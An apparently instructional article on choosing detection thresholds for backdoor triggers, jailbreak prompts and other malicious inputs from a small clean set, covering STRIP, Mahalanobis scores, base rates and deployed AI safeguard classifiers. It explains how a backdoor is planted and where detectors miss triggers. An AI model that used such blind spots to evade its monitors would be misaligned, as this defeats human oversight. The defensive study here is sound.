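# Setting a Detection Threshold for Malicious Inputs from a Small Set of Clean Samples

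## What the threshold does and what the defender has to work with

A deployed classifier is a machine-learning model in live use that sorts inputs into classes, for example by naming the road sign in a photograph or deciding whether an email is junk. A malicious input is one made to cause harm or a wrong output, such as a phishing email, a jailbreak prompt (a request worded to get a chatbot past its safety training) or an image carrying a backdoor trigger. A backdoor trigger is a pattern that an attacker planted during training so that the model gives the attacker's chosen output whenever the pattern appears. The model behaves normally without the pattern, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

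One defence is to run a detector beside the classifier. The detector gives each input a score, and a higher score means a more suspicious input. To use the scores, the defender has to pick a threshold. The detector flags every input whose score exceeds the threshold and lets the rest through.

The detector can flag a clean input, which blocks a legitimate user or wastes staff time on a review, or it can pass a malicious one, which lets the attack go ahead. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. A threshold can avoid both errors only if every malicious input scores above every clean one.

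### How STRIP computes a score

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), an early method for detecting backdoor triggers in images, shows how this works. Newer methods have surpassed it, but it is easy to follow, and *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) credits it as the first to detect triggers while treating the classifier as a black box. It relies on the fact that a trigger strong enough to override everything else in an image will also override any disturbance the defender adds.

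Gao and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits. Acting as the attacker, they stamped a small square in the bottom-right corner of 600 training images, relabelled them as 7, and trained a classifier on them along with the clean images. The model classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of stamped digits as 7. They then blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, laying one image over the other, and the model's predictions varied a lot. When they blended the same digits with a stamped 8, the model predicted 7 every time.

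STRIP turns this into a number in four steps:

1. Draw N clean images from a held-out collection (N = 100 in the main experiments) and blend each one with the incoming input.
2. Run the classifier on each blend, which gives a probability y_i for each of the M classes.
3. Compute the entropy of each blend's prediction, H_n = −Σ y_i log₂ y_i, summing over the classes.
4. Average over the blends: H = (1/N) Σ H_n.

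Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one class, 1 when it splits the probability evenly between two, and about 3.3 when it spreads it evenly over ten digits. The explanation about varying answers doesn't quite match the formula, which measures the uncertainty of each blend's prediction separately. A model that put all its probability on 5 for one blend and on 3 for another would get an entropy of 0. The method works on clean digits because overlaying two digits usually makes the prediction at least a little uncertain.

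Low entropy is suspicious, so the score is the negative entropy, −H. In the digit experiment, clean inputs had a mean entropy of 0.196. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, Gao and colleagues set the boundary at an entropy of 0.026, which makes the threshold −0.026. A typical clean digit scores about −0.196, well below the threshold, and passes. A stamped digit with an entropy of 0.001 scores −0.001, which exceeds the threshold, so the detector flags it. At this setting the detector missed 1.85% of the stamped digits, more than the "less than 1%" in the paper's summary of its results.

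On CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the separation was far wider. With one of the triggers, the lowest entropy among 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and the highest among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001. Any threshold in that gap makes no errors on those 4,000 images. But Gao and colleagues could see the gap only because they had made the triggered images. A real defender has to set the threshold from the clean scores, without knowing where the malicious scores lie.

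### Why the defender has only clean samples

The first reason is that the attacker keeps the trigger secret. Gao and colleagues note that it can have any shape, size and position, and that an attacker is very unlikely to send the victim the poisoned training images. Defenders of language models face the same difficulty. In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider a company that builds its product on somebody else's model and can only send text in and read text out. The trigger might be a word, a phrase or a sentence structure, and the company doesn't know what it is or how the attacker planted it.

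A defender with access to the training data could search it for poisoned examples, but defenders often lack that access. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that training a large image model from scratch costs too much, so people usually download a trained one from a third party and know nothing about how it was made. Further training on the defender's own data does not reliably remove a backdoor. Liu and colleagues call checking inputs one by one the "last line of defense" for somebody in this position.

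A threshold set to catch the many attacks researchers have already published may still miss new ones, which need not resemble them. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gathered 18 datasets of harmless and malicious prompts, about 105,000 in all, and trained detectors on the internal activations of language models. Fomin compared a detector's accuracy on a dataset when training included other prompts from that dataset with its accuracy when training left the dataset out. On mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a protected password, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% when the dataset was left out. Every prompt in mosscap is malicious, so the drop is entirely due to missed attacks. On harmbench, a collection of harmful requests, the detector caught only 42.8% when training left that dataset out.

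79.4% is still much better than nothing, and old attacks are useful for building the score. One of the jailbreak detectors tested in *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with 800 harmless and 800 malicious reference prompts, but its threshold is set using harmless prompts alone. This seems right given Fomin's numbers, because a threshold that catches 99% of last year's attacks is not guaranteed to do so with next year's. Fomin also points out that leaving out a dataset does not simulate an attacker who studies the detector and adapts to it, so the drop could be larger in practice.

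### The task as a one-sided test

Statisticians have a standard form for problems in which only one side is known. Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, write backdoor detection as a choice between two hypotheses about a new input x with score s(x):

- H₀: the input is clean, so s(x) comes from the same distribution as the scores of clean inputs.
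- H₁: s(x) does not come from that distribution.

The detector rejects H₀ and flags the input when the score is too high to be plausible for a clean input. The test is one-sided because only high scores suggest that an input is malicious.

Xian and colleagues stress that H₁ is not the hypothesis that the input comes from the distribution of malicious inputs, because the defender doesn't know that distribution. The clean set (the small collection of trusted, non-malicious samples that the defender holds) gives information about H₀ but not about how malicious inputs score. The defender can therefore use it to limit false alarms but not to bound missed attacks.

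The problem is much older than backdoors. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) treats it as general outlier detection, with uses from medical diagnosis to fraud, where the analyst has only a clean reference set. *Outlier* is also a more accurate word than *malicious* for what such a test finds. A flag means that the input looks unlike the clean set, and someone still has to find out why. If the clean set contains only English prompts, for example, a harmless question in Welsh may well get a high score.

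### Rates, AUROC, rank and exchangeability

To illustrate most of the vocabulary, suppose three clean inputs score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two malicious ones score 0.5 and 0.9.

The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags. The detection rate, which many papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs that it flags. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector flags the inputs that score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so the false-positive rate is 1/3 and the detection rate is 2/2. With a threshold of 0.6, it flags only the input that scores 0.9, because a score must exceed the threshold. The false-positive rate drops to 0 and the detection rate to 1/2.

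AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random malicious input scores above a random clean one. The five inputs make six pairs of one malicious and one clean input. The malicious input at 0.9 scores above all three clean ones and the one at 0.5 scores above two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Xian and colleagues measured an AUROC of 1.0 for STRIP on CIFAR10 against an attack that uses a visible patch, and 0.39 against WaNet, a later attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. An AUROC of 0.39 means that triggered images tend to look less suspicious than clean ones, which a better threshold won't fix. *MISA* (2021) gives examples in which the two sets of STRIP entropies overlap so heavily that no threshold separates them.

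AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold, so a high value can mislead. If every malicious input scores above 95% of clean inputs and below the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold with a false-positive rate of 1% lies above all of the malicious scores, so the detector catches no malicious inputs. In one test by Yi and colleagues, a detector that deletes words one at a time and measures the change in the model's output had an AUROC of 0.921 but caught only 40% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 5%.

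The rank of a clean score is its position when the defender sorts all the clean scores from lowest to highest. Here 0.1 has rank 1, 0.3 has rank 2, and 0.6, the maximum, has rank 3. Ranks let the defender make statements about false alarms without knowing the distribution of scores.

Those statements depend on one assumption, that the samples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines samples as exchangeable when every ordering is equally likely. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although they are not independent. An ace on the first deal makes an ace on the second less likely, but every order of the cards is equally likely. A clean set from January and traffic from July are not exchangeable if the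 users changed in between, because the date then helps predict the score.

A fourth clean input, exchangeable with the first three, can score below all three, in either of the two gaps between them, or above all three. If there are no ties, each of these four positions has probability 1/4, for any detector and any score distribution. That probability is over the random draw of all four inputs. Once the defender has three particular scores, the chance that the next clean input scores above the largest may be well above or below 1/4.

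### The running example: 200 clean samples

Suppose a company runs a classifier downloaded from an outside supplier, along with a detector for malicious inputs. The company has 200 inputs that its staff have checked and believe are clean. It has no examples of attacks on the model and no access to the training data.

This number of clean samples is realistic. Tehabsim and colleagues use 200 harmless prompts for one of their two ways of setting thresholds, and Huang and colleagues use 64 to 128 images. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests 20 to 100 samples, and Xian and colleagues allow their defender 1,000.

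The defender may not be able to use all 200 clean samples to set the threshold, because some detectors need clean data to build their score. The threshold part is the set of n clean samples used only to set the threshold. If the detector needs no clean data of its own, n can be 200, but if the company uses STRIP and sets aside 100 samples as blending images, n is 100.

The company also has to choose a target rate, alpha, which is the highest false-positive rate it will accept. Suppose it chooses 1%. With n = 200, a threshold at the score of rank 198 leaves two clean samples above it, or 1% of the set, while a threshold at rank 200, the highest clean score, leaves none. A threshold that flags 1% of these samples may flag more or less than 1% of future clean traffic. A different 200 samples from the same source would have given a different threshold, and a set with too few high-scoring clean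 inputs gives one that is too low. The failure probability, delta, is the chance, over the draw of the clean set, that the true false-positive rate exceeds the target rate. Bates and colleagues point out that a method can meet the target rate on average over many clean sets and still exceed it with the one set a company has.

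## Deciding how many false alarms the service can bear

The company in the running example chose a target false alarm rate of 1%, but nothing so far justifies that number. The company can work out a target before looking at any scores. To do so, it needs to know how much traffic the service gets and what will happen to a flagged input, and have at least a rough estimate of how rare attacks are.

### From daily traffic to a rate

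Suppose a much larger service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector with a detection rate of 90% flags 90 of the malicious requests. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged requests, or 0.9%, are malicious.

In general, if π is the share of requests that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

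share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

For half the flags to be right, true and false alarms must be equal in number, so the false-alarm rate must be f = πd / (1 − π). Here that is 90 / 999,900, or about 0.009%, roughly one clean request in 11,000.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
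| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

A better detection rate would barely raise the share of alarms that are real attacks. Even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, that share would still be under 1% at a 1% false-positive rate. This helps a defender who has only clean samples and so doesn't know the detection rate.

The share of malicious traffic matters much more, and the defender usually has to guess it. If 10,000 of the million requests were malicious, 48% of the flags would be right at the same 1% false-alarm rate. But the number of false alarms stays close to 10,000 in both cases. A company that doesn't know how often people attack it can still decide how many false alarms it can handle and divide that number by its traffic to get a target rate.

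*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought this argument into computer security. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. If a medical test is right 99% of the time and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (journal version, 2000) applies this to a small computer network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave about ten records each, so about 20 of the million records are signs of an attack. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms are real if detection is perfect, and 58% are real if the detection rate is 70%. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2%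 of the alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

Axelsson thought most operators would lose all faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false. The evidence came from studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and large ships, because nobody had run such experiments on computer security staff. The 50% figure is therefore a rule of thumb borrowed from other fields rather than a measured limit.

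The company in the running example is much smaller. Suppose its service gets 2,000 requests a day, and one member of staff can check 20 flags a day alongside other work. That is 1% of requests, which would justify the company's target. But if one request a day is malicious, the reviewer will see about 20 false alarms for every real attack, far worse than Axelsson's even split. The reviewer has time to check them all, but may stop paying close attention when so few are real.

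Research papers tend to use round numbers for the false-alarm rate. Tehabsim and colleagues report results at 5%, to allow comparison with earlier jailbreak detectors, and at 1%, as a stricter setting for deployment. At a million requests a day, even the stricter setting gives 10,000 false alarms. A company that needs a rate of 0.05% needs to know the detection rate at that setting, which may be far lower than the published one.

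### What happens to a flagged input

The share of flags that are correct matters most when a person has to read the flags, but the harm from each false alarm matters more when software handles the flags automatically.

Blocking is the harshest response. In the million-request example, a 1% false-alarm rate means that the detector blocks 111 clean requests for every attack it stops. Blocking is then worthwhile only if the average attack does more than 111 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked request. Help with a biological weapon would easily do that much harm, but a junk email might not. Some wrong blocks also do more harm than others. Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) point out in *CyberCane*, a study of phishing detection, that a false alarm in healthcare can delay an appointment reminder or a prescription notice.

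*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers, which check the inputs and outputs of its Claude language models and block requests for help with chemical weapons. On live traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. At a million requests a day, that would be 3,800 extra refusals, nearly all of them wrong if attacks are as rare as in the example.

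Sharma and colleagues considered this practical. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), a group that included several of the same researchers, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the 0.38% rate had "limited the deployment viability" of the earlier system. They tested their own system in a shadow deployment, where it scored live traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. That figure includes correct flags, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of the traffic.

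Cunningham and colleagues also built two systems that refused even less live traffic, 0.036% and 0.038%. They preferred the one at 0.05%, which needed far less computing and seemed harder to break. Paid testers found about 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts against it, compared with 0.009 for each of the other two. Those rates are based on one, five and two successful attacks, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

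Human review takes staff time, but a legitimate input can still go through afterwards, so a company can accept more false alarms for review than for blocking. Hakim and colleagues put two thresholds on the same score. An email above the higher one is classified as phishing, and an email between the two goes to a reviewer. The lower threshold allows eight times the false-positive rate of the higher one. If the target for the higher threshold is 1%, about 7% of legitimate emails go to a reviewer. For a hospital that gets 10,000 legitimate emails a day, that is 700 emails to read, or nearly twelve hours of work at a minute each. Reviewers may not have that much time, so it makes more sense to base the lower threshold on the hours they have than on a fixed multiple of the blocking rate.

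When hackers are rare among users, acting on every alarm costs too much, but ignoring the alarms makes the detector useless. As a middle course, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to the alarms.

A service can tolerate a high false-positive rate from its first check if a second, slower check follows. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the first check is a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers the language model has already produced while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores decides whether to refuse. At a million requests a day, this would mean 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. When the first check wrongly flags a clean request, the main consequence is some extra computing. The system needs 3.5% of the extra computing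 that the previous generation needed.

The larger classifier checks only the inputs that the probe flags, so the first threshold has to be low. In an earlier version, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the first check flagged the vast majority of attacks from their own testers. A company with only clean samples can't do that, but it can base the threshold on its budget. If it can pay for second checks on 5% of its traffic, the target false alarm rate for the first check is about 5%. A small clean set also gives much better information about a rate of 5% than about one of 0.05%, as a later section explains.

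A company can also send flagged requests to a weaker model. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, the older Claude Opus 4.8 replies instead. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". It tuned the safeguards to be cautious, knowing that they would catch some harmless requests, and said that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

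Three weeks later, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic added a stricter classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The post doesn't give the size of the increase. A company that expects to tighten its detector after each new attack would do well to start with a false-alarm rate below the highest its users will tolerate.

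Users also care whether they can see that a request has been restricted. Fable 5 at first limited its help with developing advanced language models without any notice to the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, less than any of the refusal rates above. Users still objected, and the software developer Simon Willison wrote that Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Anthropic apologised and made the switch to the weaker model visible.

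In a statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said it had hidden the limits because attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. A hidden safeguard, it said, can be narrower and produce very few false positives. The company told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. It therefore accepted a higher false-positive rate in return for making the limits visible. That seems right, because a user who doesn't know about a false alarm can't report it or rephrase the request.

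### Many checks in one conversation

Anthropic's 5% figure for Fable 5 is a share of sessions, while the 0.05% in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a share of queries. The two are not comparable because one session can contain many checks.

Suppose a detector checks each conversation 20 times, with a false-positive rate of 1% at each check. If the errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of clean conversations. In practice the figure is probably lower, because a conversation that sets off one false alarm is likely to set off others. If the same clean conversations were flagged at every check, the figure would be only 1%.

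Some services run far more than twenty checks. For Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic says that its classifiers run on every request and review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory, so text that the user never typed can cause a false alarm. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold, so a 500-token answer gets 500 checks. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single high score doesn't stop a harmless answer.

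The company could divide its target by the number of checks. With 20 checks at 0.05% each, the detector can't flag more than 1% of clean conversations, no matter how the errors cluster. But 0.05% is one check in 2,000, and 200 clean samples give almost no information about scores that rare.

It is better to set the threshold on whole conversations:

1. Collect clean conversations and run the detector on everything that it would check in live use.
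2. Keep only the highest score from each conversation.
3. Set the threshold from these highest scores, with the target rate now meaning the share of clean conversations that the detector flags.

Suppose one clean conversation has scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, a second has 0.3 and 0.7, and a third has 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. The company keeps only the highest score from each, which gives 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector flags only the second conversation. The highest score is enough because if any score in a conversation exceeds the threshold, the highest one does too. The highest scores also already reflect how strongly the errors cluster, so nobody has to estimate it.

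Each conversation contributes only its highest score, so two hundred clean messages from ten conversations give a sample of just ten (n = 10). The clean conversations also need to be about as long as the live ones, because a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high score. A threshold set on five-message chats will flag too many clean fifty-message chats.

Axelsson also had to choose a unit, and grouped the million daily log records into 100,000 events of ten records each. A false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 events then gave one false alarm a day, while the same rate for single records would have given ten. A company can choose whichever unit its users will notice, as long as it uses the same one for the traffic count, the clean set and the target. If the unit is a conversation and the false-positive rate is 1%, someone who has five conversations a day will get a false alarm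 about every three weeks.

### Who gets the false alarms

A false-positive rate is an average over all clean inputs, and most of the false alarms can fall on a small group. Suppose biologists send 2% of a service's clean requests, and the detector flags 30% of theirs but only 0.4% of everybody else's. The overall rate is about 1%, which meets a 1% target, but the service is nearly unusable for biologists. Similarly, if an image classifier has ten equally common classes and all the false alarms fall on one, an overall rate of 1% is a rate of 10% for that class.

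Fable 5, for example, launched with almost all biology queries blocked, although its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Even people who wanted to understand a lab result or study for a biology course got the weaker model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate them, but the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months.

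Two detectors with the same average false alarm rate can also flag a particular group of harmless requests at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and two separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe still flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, a difference that would not show in the averages alone.

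Published false-alarm rates may leave out some legitimate users who are blocked. In a description of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic counts debugging, log analysis and secure coding as benign, so blocking them is a false positive. Penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's system with permission, is in a category that the classifiers are meant to block, so stopping an honest tester doesn't count as an error. A company should decide which users it counts as clean before it chooses a false-alarm rate.

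Improving the score is the most thorough remedy. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless biology requests, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than students. Organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity can instead apply for Mythos, the same model without some of the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

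A company that downloaded its classifier and detector may be unable to retrain either, but it could set a separate threshold for each group to control that group's false-positive rate without affecting the others. Each threshold would then depend on only part of an already small clean set. If the running example's classifier has ten classes, its 200 clean samples become ten sets of about 20. Even with the threshold at the highest of 20 clean scores, a new clean input from the same source has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it, or nearly 5%. With all 200 samples in one set, the chance is 1 in 201. Ten thresholds also give ten chances to draw an unlucky set of samples. For a group that makes up 2% of the traffic, the company would have about four clean samples, too few to notice that the group has a problem.

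## Collecting the clean samples and keeping some back for the threshold

Some detectors need clean data to build their score, for example to work out what a typical clean input looks like. In that case, the defender uses some of the clean samples to build the score and keeps the rest for the threshold, to see how high clean inputs score.

With only 200 clean samples, using all of them both to fit the score and to set the threshold makes the threshold too low, so the detector flags too many clean inputs. This happens because the fitted score adjusts to the peculiarities of those samples, and they then score as less unusual than new clean samples would.

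### How large the error can be

Mahalanobis distance is a common score for which this error can be worked out exactly. It uses features, which are numbers that the classifier computes from an input on the way to choosing a class. The score measures how far an input's features lie from the clean average, and gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean inputs rarely vary. If m clean samples have mean x̄ and covariance matrix S (a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together), the squared distance of an input x is

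T² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄).

Statisticians call this Hotelling's T-squared. Factories plot it on control charts to spot products with unusual measurements. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives one limit for the products used to estimate x̄ and S and another for future products.

Suppose there are p = 512 features and m = 1,000 clean samples, and the features follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). If the company knew the true mean and covariance, clean inputs would score exactly 512 on average, or one per feature. But it has to estimate both, which affects the scores of the samples used for the estimate and the scores of new samples in opposite ways.

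For the fitted samples, the average follows from the definition of S, which is the sum of (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ divided by m − 1. Adding up the m scores gives (m − 1) times the trace of S⁻¹S, which is (m − 1)p. The average is therefore

p(m − 1)/m = 512 × 999/1,000 ≈ 511.5.

For a new clean sample, two errors multiply. The estimated mean is slightly off, which raises the score by a factor of 1 + 1/m. The inverse of S is also too large on average, by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − p − 2), because S underestimates the variation in some directions and the score divides by it. The average is

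p(m² − 1)/(m(m − p − 2)) = 512 × 999,999/(1,000 × 486) ≈ 1,053.

The limit for future products in *Multivariate Control Charts* comes from a distribution with this same average.

The fitted scores barely overlap with the scores of new clean samples. *On the Distribution of Hotelling's T² Statistic* (Williams, Woodall and colleagues) gives the exact distribution of the fitted scores. The fitted scores have a standard deviation of about 22, so the highest of the 1,000 will be around 585. New clean scores have a standard deviation of about 95, and fewer than one in a billion would fall below 585. A threshold at the highest fitted score would therefore flag practically every new clean input.

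The formula also implies that no sample used in the fit can score above (m − 1)²/m, or 998, because an extreme sample increases the variance in S along its own direction. Even a threshold of 998 would flag about 71% of new clean inputs.

The gap depends on the number of features relative to the number of samples. With 10 features and 1,000 samples, the averages are 9.99 and 10.12, so the gap hardly matters. With 512 features, bringing the average for new inputs down to 521 would take about 30,000 samples.

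### A published score that does both jobs

In 2023 Xian and colleagues proposed a version of this score for detecting backdoor triggers. They knew that the ordinary covariance matrix is unstable with so many features, so they replaced S with

M = (1 − β)S + β(tr(S)/d)I,

where d is the number of features, tr(S) is the sum of their variances and I is the identity matrix. This is called shrinkage. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how far to pull S towards a simple matrix that treats all features alike. They used 0.5 for most of their image experiments and 0.7 for text.

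The method as written uses the same 1,000 clean samples to estimate the mean and covariance and to compute the scores that set the threshold (a later section explains the rule). But its guarantee on the false-positive rate assumes that the scores are independent and identically distributed. These scores are not independent, because each depends on the same estimated mean and covariance, and they tend to be lower than the scores of new clean samples.

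The appendix describes a split, but only for choosing β. Xian and colleagues divided the clean set into a larger and a smaller part, fitted the score on the larger part, and compared the scores of the two parts with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They kept a β for which the test showed no significant difference. This addresses the right problem, but the test is least sensitive at the extremes, where the threshold lies. The paper doesn't mention keeping the smaller part back to set the threshold.

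Even so, the measured false-positive rates matched the theoretical bound for all ten attacks on both image datasets, averaged over ten runs. They also matched for β from 0.3 to 0.7, so fitted and new samples must have scored similarly in these experiments.

Shrinkage alone would not achieve this. With 512 independent features of equal variance and β = 0.5, fitted samples would score about 450 on average and new ones about 580, so a threshold at the highest fitted score would still flag most new clean inputs. But the features of a trained network tend to be strongly correlated, so most of the variation lies in a few directions that 1,000 samples can estimate well, which is probably why the method worked. The published plots, however, cover target rates from 0 to 1, and a false-positive rate of 2% would be hard to tell from 1% on that scale. A company that copies the method should still set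 the threshold on samples it didn't use to fit the score.

### Dividing 100 samples

If the company has only 100 clean samples, the simplest choice is to build the score with 50 and set the threshold with the other 50. Bates and colleagues use an even split, though they note that the parts can differ in size. They point out that splitting needs less computing than the other available methods, and their stronger guarantees require splitting.

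Splitting the clean samples in half leaves less data for each purpose. The highest of 50 clean scores is the highest threshold the company can read directly from the data. A new clean input has a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of exceeding it, so the company can't meet a target false positive rate of 1%, even on average.

The score also gets worse with fewer samples. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses five training examples per class to test how well Mahalanobis distance detects requests that a dialogue system was not built to handle. Detection was poor when the covariance matrix was computed from 60 data points, but competitive when it was computed from 30,000.

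With 512 features, even all 100 samples are too few for S to have an inverse. The generalised inverse can replace it, but *High dimensionality* (2019) proves that this puts every fitted sample at exactly the same distance from the centre. Here all 100 would score 98.01, so their scores would give no information about how clean inputs vary. The error can also change direction. If the features were independent with equal variance, new clean inputs would average only about 24, and a threshold of 98.01 would flag almost none of them.

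A simpler score needs fewer samples. *MMDCP* (2025) uses one that estimates only the variance of each feature and ignores how features vary together. This requires estimating 512 numbers instead of 131,328, but the score may miss an attack in which every feature looks normal and only the combination is strange. The clean samples still need to be split, because those used to fit the score get lower scores than new ones. With Gaussian features and 50 samples used for fitting, those samples would average about 502 and new ones about 544.

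The second choice is to use a fixed score, such as one from a detector that somebody else has already trained. The company can then use all 100 samples to set the threshold. If it sets the threshold at the highest score among them, a new clean input has a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding it, just under 1%. But the detector may not suit the company's traffic and may catch fewer attacks.

The company can also build a score from other data, such as public photographs. If those data poorly match the company's own inputs, detection suffers, but the false-positive rate doesn't, because neither the threshold part nor future clean inputs were used to build the score. But trying several detectors on the threshold part and keeping the one that looks best counts as fitting.

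The third choice is cross-fitting, which gives every sample both jobs but never at the same time:

1. Divide the 100 samples into ten groups of ten.
2. Build the score on nine of the groups and use it to score the tenth.
3. Repeat until each group has had its turn, which gives 100 scores of samples that were new to the score that judged them.

*Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) describes this and related schemes, which make the result depend less on a single unlucky split. The extreme version leaves out one sample at a time, so it needs 100 fits for 100 samples.

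The company then has ten slightly different scores and must decide which to use on live traffic. It can keep all ten and combine their results, but each live input then has to be scored ten times. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) includes this option. The company can also build one final score from all 100 samples, which won't match the ten exactly. For Mahalanobis distance with 20 Gaussian features, held-out samples would average 26.5 and new inputs under the final score would average 25.6. The threshold would therefore be slightly too high, but this error is much smaller than the one from reusing fitted samples, which would average 19.8.

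| Choice with 100 samples | Samples that build the score | Scores for the threshold | Lowest average false-positive rate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | 50 | 2% | A poorer score and too few samples for a 1% target |
| Fixed score | 0 | 100 | 1% | The score may not suit the traffic |
| Ten-group cross-fitting | 90 at a time | 100 | About 1% | Ten fits and a weaker guarantee |

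The guarantee is weaker because the 100 scores are not independent. Any two of the ten fits share most of their samples.

For a 1% target and 100 samples, a fixed score seems best if a decent one exists. If the company in the running example uses STRIP, it could blend inputs with public photographs and keep all 200 of its clean samples for the threshold.

### Duplicates and near-duplicates

Two hundred samples can contain much less information if many of them are duplicates. If the company has ten copies each of 20 different images, the highest score is the highest of only 20, so on average about 4.8% of new clean inputs will exceed it, rather than the 0.5% it would expect from 200 different images.

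Software can easily find exact copies. Near-duplicates, such as neighbouring frames of a video, emails written from one template, and cropped or rotated versions of one photograph, are harder to find. Survey statisticians have a formula that accounts for similarity within groups of samples. If the samples come in groups of k, and ρ is the correlation within a group, n samples are equivalent to about n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. Here, ρ measures the correlation in whether samples' scores exceed the threshold. With a correlation of 0.3, 200 messages, ten from each of 20 users, are equivalent to about 54 independent messages.

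Duplicates also undermine the split. If one copy of an image is used to build the score and another is in the threshold part, the second copy gets a low score, as a fitted sample would. The company should keep all the frames of a video, or all the messages from one user, in the same part of the split, and in the same group when cross-fitting.

Deleting every repeat isn't always right, though. If a tenth of the service's emails really do come from one template, a random sample of 200 should contain about 20 of them, and removing 19 would make the clean set less like the traffic. Repeats that turn up in independent random draws do no harm. The trouble comes from collecting samples in bunches, such as everything that one user sent in an afternoon. It is better to draw requests at random from several weeks of logs and have staff check each one. (A later section covers clean samples that come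 from the wrong source altogether.)

### Malicious inputs in the clean set

Staff can miss a malicious input, especially if it carries a trigger that people can't see. If one request in 2,000 is malicious and the company draws 200 at random, there is about a 10% chance that the unchecked sample contains at least one malicious request.

A single malicious sample in the clean set can raise the threshold far too high. If the threshold is the highest score in the set and the clean samples score up to 0.6, one malicious sample at 0.95 raises the threshold to 0.95. The detector will then miss every attack that scores between 0.6 and 0.95.

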